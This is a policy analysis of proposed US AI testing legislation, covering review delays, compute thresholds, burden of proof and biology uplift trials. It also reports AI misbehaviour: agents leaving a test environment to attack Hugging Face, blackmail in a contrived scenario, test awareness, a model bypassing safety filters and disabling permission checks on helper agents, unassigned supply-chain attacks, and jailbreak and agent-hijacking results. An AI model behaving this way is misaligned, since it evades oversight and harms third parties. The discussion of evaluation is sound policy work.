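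How much a delay would set a developer back depends on whether it accumulates. Suppose an American developer releases a model every four months and each one waits 30 days for a review. If the company keeps working on the next model during each review, every release comes 30 days late, but the delays don't add up. A hypothetical eight-month lead over Chinese rivals would shrink to seven months and stay there. The real loss would be somewhat larger, because the company would also lose a month of revenue and user feedback.

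Restrictions on internal use would do more harm, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. According to leaks that The Blaze attributes to Axios, the administration's framework limits the use of a new model by a company's own staff during the 30 days. S. 2938 would restrict only access from outside the company, so in this respect the compulsory bill could slow research less than the voluntary process does. But S. 2938 has no time limit, and a six-month review would seriously damage an eight-month lead.

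Jon Clay of the cybersecurity company Trend Micro made a more moderate version of this argument to PYMNTS about the Romney framework in 2024. He said the United States should not restrict its own development while other countries moved ahead, but he made an exception for advances that posed "a material threat to humanity or U.S. critical infrastructure". The framework dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, so Clay's principle is compatible with most of what the senators proposed.

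### Costs that only large firms can bear

Reason complained that Hawley's bills would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, has long made a related argument about technology regulation on behalf of start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". The firm argues that big companies can afford compliance departments and may even welcome rules that keep out competitors.

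For developers that train a covered model from scratch, testing probably costs little compared with training. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Spending $5 million on tests would add less than 4%. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would also carry out at least some of the tests itself, which would help a new company more than a requirement to hire an auditor.

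The argument is stronger for companies that adapt other people's models. Under S. 2938, a start-up that spent $50,000 retraining downloaded weights could face the same duty and the same minimum fine as the original developer. An exemption for small modifications would solve most of this problem, but Congress would have to write it carefully because removing a model's safeguards can also cost little.

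Voluntary testing can favour large companies too. To take part, a developer needs an agreement with the government, and by May 2026 five large developers had announced agreements. De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations had early access to models under the administration's process, with no published eligibility rules, and that small firms and researchers would never be able to negotiate such access.

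### Federal copies of model weights

Chemical Facility Security News objected that nothing in S. 2938 would stop the Energy Department from sharing the model weights and other material it collected, on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. The bill contains no such restriction, but other laws limit disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such material without authority.

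Theft is the more serious danger. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers got into the Energy Department's business networks through a routine software update, although the department said its national security functions were unaffected. A second copy of a model's weights gives thieves a second place to try. If the developer and the government each had an independent 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would nearly double, to about 4%. An office that held every developer's weights would also be a more attractive target than any one company.

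Officials could do most of this testing without their own copy of the model, either on the developer's premises or through a secure connection to a version with its safeguards removed. Trump's June order makes government access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and Congress could add the same protections to S. 2938. Working directly on the weights also lets testers retrain a model or look for signs that it recognises a test, but they could do that on the developer's machines too.

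### Relying on existing law

The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The offenses it lists, including hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, were already federal crimes. Hawley's liability proposal also relies on the courts, though it would need a new statute.

Prosecution works best against people who mean to commit a crime. The main federal hacking statute requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. That makes prosecution a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face, because no one has shown that a person intended OpenAI's agents to leave their test environment. Like a lawsuit, a prosecution also comes only after the damage.

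The export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June are a stronger example of existing government power. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, citing Reuters, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with officials on releases of "future models".

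So officials can already stop a model, or at least make selling it impractical, but they lack a dependable way to find out which models to worry about. De Mooy notes that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act. In Anthropic's case, Amazon researchers had found the problem. The episode also left Anthropic with obligations that it had negotiated under pressure and that its competitors may not share. A testing law could impose the same obligations on all of these companies.

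### Bills that would fund testing without requiring it

In 2024 some senators tried to expand the government's ability to test models without giving it power over their release. On 18 April, two days after Romney's group sent its letter, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with three colleagues. It would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law, supported voluntary standards, and created places where agencies, national laboratories and companies could test models together. Cantwell presented it mainly as a way to keep the United States in the lead, an argument that doesn't depend on proof that models are dangerous. The Commerce Committee approved the bill that July, but the full Senate never passed it.

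The U.S. Senate's draft *Department of Energy AI Act*, which Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the same month, would authorise much more money, at $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. Most of the programme is about building AI for science, energy and national security. At least eight research centres would each get at least $30 million a year, and at least a tenth of the money would go to education and training.

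The draft also includes a programme to "evaluate and mitigate" the risks of AI. Officials would begin by classifying those risks, and the list they would have to cover is broad:

- generating classified information;
- helping with nuclear weapons information;
- helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and threats to infrastructure and energy security;
- helping to write malware;
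- undermining public trust in AI or in national security;
- deceiving a human operator or working against the operator's goals;
- acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions.

The last two items appeared more than a year before S. 2938 proposed a programme at the same department to test for scheming and loss of control. But the 2024 programme would neither require developers to submit models nor impose fines. The draft also doesn't set aside a specific sum for the risk work, so a Secretary more interested in supercomputers could spend very little on it.

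The draft's nine findings describe the department's laboratories, computers, data and existing duties, but include no results from testing an AI model. That omission matters less here than in S. 5616, because this bill would not let an official block a product. The more awkward problem is that the department would develop its own "best-in-class" models while judging the risks of models made by others.

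Of the two Energy Department bills, Manchin's offered money but no authority over developers, while S. 2938 offers only the authority. A law that provided both would have a much better chance of working, particularly if Congress paid for the testers a year or two before developers' obligations began.

Cantwell has since moved partway towards mandatory rules. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported in October that she had released principles for AI legislation. According to Crowell & Moring, the principles would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, including loss of control over agents and dangerous cyber capabilities. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which received S. 2938, so she will probably have considerable influence over any testing bill once her party takes the majority in January.

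### Who found the alarming results

Much of the most worrying evidence about AI models came from companies that didn't have to publish it. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional engineer, and that an outside evaluator had advised against releasing an early version of the model. In September 2026 the company reported shutting down several efforts by scientists that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

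Supporters of voluntary testing can reasonably count this as a success, and a legal duty could make companies less frank. S. 5616 would have relied on the developer to run the test, and a developer would have a reason to test less thoroughly if a bad result could lead to a prohibition.

But the public can't tell from published results how much companies leave out. Suppose six developers each discover a serious fault and four publish it. The public sees the same four frank reports it would see if the other two had found nothing, and may conclude that the industry is open. Somebody outside the companies needs access to the unpublished results to tell these cases apart.

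There is some evidence that the omissions matter. Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Readers learned of those warnings from the newspaper rather than from OpenAI. One report about one company doesn't show that the practice is common, but voluntary publication will tend to miss cases like this because the people who decide what to publish are the ones the information would embarrass.

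### What government testers have added

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions with weakened or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified settings. This is good access, better than most academics get, but the announcement gives no results.

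A few results have reached the public in other ways. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that publicly known jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using and pose as the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

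The ChatGPT Agent case is the clearest evidence that government testers can find flaws that a capable developer has missed. It also shows voluntary cooperation working well, since OpenAI gave CAISI access and acted on what it found. But the public knows the details because OpenAI chose to describe them in a blog post. If it hadn't, the evaluation would presumably be one of those that appear only in CAISI's total.

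One of CAISI's most detailed public reports covers DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test its models because anyone can download them. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI has published far less about the unreleased American models that it tests by agreement, and De Mooy writes that within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports.

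Government testers know things about nuclear weapons that AI companies can't legally learn for themselves. Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's warheads. The agency tests Claude for nuclear and radiological risks but gives the company only broad measures and guidance, to protect classified information. Anthropic doesn't publish the results. One public product of the work is a *classifier*, an automatic filter that told harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. Neither a private auditor without clearances nor the developer alone could have built it in the same way, which supports Gottheimer's view that outside testers can't replace the government here.

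Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent but publishes more. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended one. Anthropic had already described the model as unusually good at hacking, and the institute added an independent measurement of that ability.

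The institute's work on GPT-6 Astra is more troubling because the model did something nobody had asked it to do. OpenAI supplied a pre-release version with its filters against cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%. The attacks were simulated, and the figures are weak evidence of how Astra behaves with its filters on. Still, the sponsors of S. 5616 lacked a comparison of successive models on one test in 2024.

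### What they could not compel

None of these testers could require a company to hand over a model, give them more time with it or fix a fault. The same is true of the review process under Trump's order. The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August 2026 but has kept it secret, and neither officials nor companies have to publish a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News. The main public account of Astra's review comes from Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said that the company had submitted the model and that the process was "productive".

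Some secrecy is necessary, since a full report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals. De Mooy proposes that the government classify the technical findings but publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She points out that officials have for decades told companies which products export rules cover while keeping their assessment methods classified.

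Congress could require testing without giving anyone a veto over releases. A short law could require developers above the threshold to give federal testers access to a model for a fixed period, and require the testers to publish a summary of what they found. The developer could release the model when the period ended. This would answer most of the objections about licensing, delay and stored weights. People who think some models should never be released would not be satisfied, and a developer could still ignore the findings.

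Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose pre-release access to new American models, and the public would lose the government tester that has recently disclosed the most.

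## What test result should stop a release

Of the two main bills, only S. 5616 would have officials decide which test results justify keeping a model off the market. The required evaluation would first check whether the model's outputs pose a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk that is "increased compared to baseline risk". The Under Secretary could then prohibit the release, but only if the developer hadn't sufficiently mitigated that risk.

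S. 5616 defines the baseline as a measure of "the ability of a person" to create such a threat without access to a covered model. It doesn't specify who the person is, although a model might help a student a great deal and a weapons scientist hardly at all. The person may also use AI models below the compute threshold. As those models improve, the baseline will rise, and a covered model will have to be more dangerous to exceed it.

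Developers also have to choose a baseline for their own tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used Kimi K3 as the baseline in a biology trial of Beam; both are open-weight models. This is a fair way to measure what Beam adds to the models people already have. But if every developer did this, the risk could keep growing while each test showed only a small increase. S. 5616 avoids this problem for covered models because its baseline excludes all of them.

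### One trial, several verdicts

The RAND experiment and the other biology studies of 2023 and 2024 tested planning and information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could do the laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 153 novices to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

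The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), which was no better than the five of 76 without them (6.6%).

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that people with the models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, a substantial hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit.

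A regulator could reach different verdicts from these figures, depending on the rule:

| Rule | Verdict on the trial |
|---|---|
| Officials must show a statistically significant rise in completion of the core tasks | No increase |
| Officials must show that some increase is more likely than not | Increase (85.5% probability for a typical task) |
| The developer must rule out any increase | Not ruled out |
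| The developer must rule out a tripling of success at a typical task | Ruled out, since 2.62 is below 3 |

S. 5616 doesn't specify which of these rules applies, and its wording supports conflicting readings. The Under Secretary may prohibit a model if she determines that it "poses" insufficiently mitigated risks, which suggests that she has to prove the danger. But in her review she must also determine whether the developer "has sufficiently mitigated" those risks, which suggests that the developer has to prove safety. Courts usually give agencies some latitude on technical questions, so they might uphold either reading.

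A weak test favours whichever side doesn't bear the burden of proof. Under S. 5616 the developer would run the evaluation. If officials had to prove an increase, the developer could test 20 people, find nothing significant and release the model. The same small trial would count against the developer if it had to rule an increase out. The prison terms behind the ban are a good reason to put the burden on officials, but only if the rules also set a minimum trial size.

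If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a trial needs about 640 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. That is about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The developer would have to run the trial before giving notice, because eight weeks of laboratory work would take up most of a 90-day review. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that such trials typically assess one model at a time, so the developer might also have to repeat the trial for its next model.

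The rules would also have to fix the main outcome in advance. Hong and colleagues say they designed their pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished. That is sensible in research, but an official who could choose the analysis after seeing the results could often get the verdict she wanted.

Other features of the trial make its result hard to apply to a model on sale today. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment, which an attacker would have to obtain, and switched off the models' safety classifiers. Both choices probably made success more likely than it would be in practice. But the models are now old, and their users had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

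A larger trial with current models would show how much they help novices in a laboratory, but Congress would still have to decide how much help is too much or leave that decision to the Under Secretary. In the pooled analysis, the models made success at the core tasks an estimated 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 1,000 novices tried, about 87 would succeed with a model, plausibly anywhere from 45 to 155, compared with 66 without one. Whether 21 more successes per 1,000 novices are tolerable depends on how many people would try and what they would make.

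### Why Anthropic's models are CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic makes similar decisions about its own models, with a different burden of proof at each of two thresholds. A model reaches the first, *CB-1*, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, *CB-2*, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

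In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 rated the underlying model CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic gave the same ratings to Claude Opus 5 in July, and to Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, in the *System Card* (2026) for each.

Anthropic wrote that it would give Mythos 5 the CB-1 rating "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". Some evidence supported the rating, since the model scored 0.56 on a virology test that includes images, while experts averaged 0.221. But Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for strong results on biology benchmarks, and novices using them still didn't complete the core tasks more often. A CB-1 rating therefore means that Anthropic can't rule out serious help to novices, even if it hasn't measured any.

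This default is reasonable because Anthropic responds to a CB-1 rating by adding filters, access controls and protection against theft, while still selling the model. If the same rating led to a ban, all of these models would be off the market on evidence that nobody considers conclusive.

For CB-2, Anthropic looks for evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. It described its decision on Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for previous models. The strongest evidence for a CB-2 rating came from an exercise with six teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

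The model rarely had new ideas and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, which counted against a CB-2 rating. In a separate exercise on catastrophic biological scenarios, every team's plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also couldn't test whether the model's biological designs would work.

Six teams are too few to settle this. If the two kinds of team were equally good, general biologists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, and the specialists did slightly better. Neither exercise included teams working without the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, also objects that Anthropic's conclusion depends on human-run tests with few experts.

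A better test would use more teams, give some of them no model, and have a laboratory build harmless versions of the designs. This would show whether the model can replace an expert, which is the factual part of the dispute, but not where to set the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic changed its wording from assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helps an expert team without replacing an expert could meet the old wording and miss the new one. Because a company can revise its own policy, a law that bans models shouldn't depend on a definition in that policy.

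Mythos 5 could fall short of CB-2 and still fail the first step under S. 5616. Anthropic thinks the model can probably speed up expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success" in developing a new biological weapon. If the "person" in the bill is an expert, that is an increase over the baseline. The release decision would then depend on the safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with strict biology filters and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

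But safeguards can change after a review. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology. The change may have been sensible, but S. 5616 would apparently not require a new evaluation, because the model was already deployed. If officials clear a model because of its filters, they need to know when those filters change.

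### From a test to a likelihood

S. 2938 would have the Energy Department collect data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents" for each model, including scheming and loss of control. A contrived test can show that a model is capable of such behaviour, but the likelihood of an incident also depends on how often the circumstances that lead to it arise. If a situation occurs in a share *s* of tasks, and the model misbehaves in a share *b* of those situations, the expected number of incidents in *N* tasks is *N* × *s* × *b*.

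A test measures only *b*, how often the model misbehaves when a given situation arises. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, *b* was 84%. If a situation like that arose once in every 10 million tasks, a billion tasks would produce about 84 incidents. If it arose once in a billion tasks, a billion tasks would probably produce one or none. Anthropic invented the situation, so the test can't show *s*, how often it arises in real use.

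Even *b* may be wrong, because a model may act differently when it detects a test. Apollo and OpenAI found that awareness of being tested made their trained models behave better. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness, which the model didn't always mention in its written reasoning. Awareness of being graded was lower in ordinary use. A model might also behave worse in a test if it treats the scenario as fiction, so the measured rate isn't a reliable upper or lower limit.

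Good results are also less reassuring than they look. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent test runs, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail up to 300 times a day, and possibly more if real use differs from the test runs.

Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model occasionally worked around safety filters and very rarely launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. This rate is much closer than the 84% figure to a measure of how likely such behavior is in real use. But it covers only what the monitors caught inside one company, and customers may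 use the model very differently.

Records of misuse have a similar limit. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic said the five biology cases it had shut down "provide evidence of capability" but could not show that anyone would use that capability to develop a weapon. The cases also don't show how many similar users the company missed, so no one can calculate a rate of misuse from them.

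Anthropic's risk assessment shows how much real events can add to test results. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low" in June and July, then raised it to "low" in August, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A regulator relying on the June rating would have had to revise it within three months.

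Officials could check how well the tests predict behaviour by recording an expected incident rate before each release and comparing it with the rate in real use. Outside auditors would need to check a sample of the monitoring records. S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary demand materials "necessary to carry out the program", which could arguably include those records. After doing this for several models, officials would know which tests to trust. Until then, an alarming result from a contrived scenario is a good reason to require a fix and a retest, but not enough on its own to justify a ban.

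### Does 10^26 still pick out the right models?

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a rate that MIRI also used in its response to the senators. At that rate, a level of performance that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's order set the threshold, would have taken about 4 × 10^24 by November 2026. Amodei had told senators that efficiency was roughly doubling every year, which gives about 1.2 × 10^25. Both rates are estimates of general trends, and efficiency in biology or hacking may have improved faster or slower.

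Reflection AI's Beam, from November 2026, is an example of what developers can now build below the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses at each step by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text, and then by six. For Beam, that is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold in both bills.

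The calculation leaves out later training, which is now a large part of the total. Reflection AI also used 10,500 advanced chips for four weeks of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that stage would have taken about 10^25 operations, three times as many as the initial training. The real figure may be well above or below this, but for Beam to reach 10^26 operations in total, the chips would have had to sustain nearly ten times the assumed rate.

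Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into running the model while it attempts tasks, and the two bills might count this differently. S. 2938 defines "computing power" to include resources used to "run" models. S. 5616 does not define the term, so a developer near the threshold could argue that only computing used to adjust the model's weights counts as training.

Beam would probably fall outside both bills, although Reflection AI says it performs competitively with larger models such as GLM-5.2. The company reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove that behavior with further training. Beam shows that a capable model can be far below the threshold even when it is released as downloadable weights, the hardest form to recall, though none of this proves that Beam is dangerous.

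Another gap is that a developer can copy a large model by training a small one on its answers, and neither bill specifies whether the large model's compute counts. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* mentions a large hidden effort to copy the abilities of one of Anthropic's models in this way.

Government testers could check whether the threshold still works by giving the same biology and hacking tests to models trained with different amounts of compute. They could start with open-weight models, which they can test without the developer's permission. If only models above 10^26 operations got worrying scores, the threshold would still work. If several smaller models scored as high, Congress should lower it or add a quick automated test for models somewhat below it. Testers would also need compute figures from developers, who often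 don't publish them. Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5, for example, doesn't include one.

### Is release the right moment?

Both bills define deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". This definition fits deliberate misuse by outsiders, who usually need access to do harm, much better than it fits the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the incidents that led Anthropic to revise its rating also came from evaluations.

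Some duties in both bills would still have applied to an unreleased model above the compute threshold:

| Duty | Would it apply during internal testing? |
|---|---|
| **S. 5616** | |
| Follow federal standards on red-teaming and reducing risk | Yes |
| Follow cybersecurity standards for model weights | Yes |
| Report on following both sets of standards | Yes |
| Run the federal evaluation and notify officials | Only if the developer was seeking to deploy the model |
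| **S. 2938** | |
| Participate in the federal testing programme | Yes |
| Hand over materials | Yes, if the Energy Secretary asked |
| Stay off the market until compliant | No effect on internal use |
| **Either bill** | |
| Report an incident | No such duty |

The answers for S. 5616 assume that a court would disregard the bill's requirement that a covered model be "accessible to users in the United States", or would count the company's staff as users. The bill's definition of a developer supports this broad reading because it includes anyone taking steps to start a training run.

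The older bill contains the duty most likely to have helped against the Hugging Face attack. Its red-teaming standards must address cyber risks "during the development and training" of a model, so the Under Secretary could have required developers to isolate and monitor hacking tests. The cybersecurity standards would have been less useful because they are meant to keep intruders out. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would develop "recommended containment protocols", but developers could ignore them.

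It is also unclear who counts as outside a developer's custody. The phrase presumably covers access by outside people, because if it meant only that the weights had left the company's servers, it would exclude every chatbot a developer hosts itself. Outside evaluators such as METR might then count, and so might contractors. Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models while the bioweapon filters were off.

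S. 5616 would require a completed federal evaluation before contractors or outside evaluators could get access to a model. This would be a serious problem because developers use contractors' feedback to train models and outside evaluators to find faults. Congress could exempt both groups, on condition that the developer monitors their use and protects the model. S. 2938 would cause less of a problem because a developer already participating in the programme could share the model.

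The right time to check a model depends on the risk. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from internal use than from outside use, and it describes a review that takes place before models are used internally. For that risk, it makes more sense to check a model before staff give it broad access to company systems than before release. A model's weights can also be stolen before release. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

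Release still has practical advantages as a trigger. Officials can see when a product goes on sale, but they would need inspectors or whistleblowers to learn about internal use. A model also has no safety score before its first test, so rules that apply that early would have to cover the conditions of testing, such as isolation and monitoring.

A compulsory record of serious incidents would help Congress decide when to require a review. Each entry would include whether the model was in training, testing, internal use or public use, and whether a test before release could have caught the problem. If most serious incidents happened after release and earlier tests had shown warning signs, the approach in S. 5616 would look sound. If most happened before release, as in the summer of 2026, a review just before release would miss them, no matter how well officials had set the passing score.
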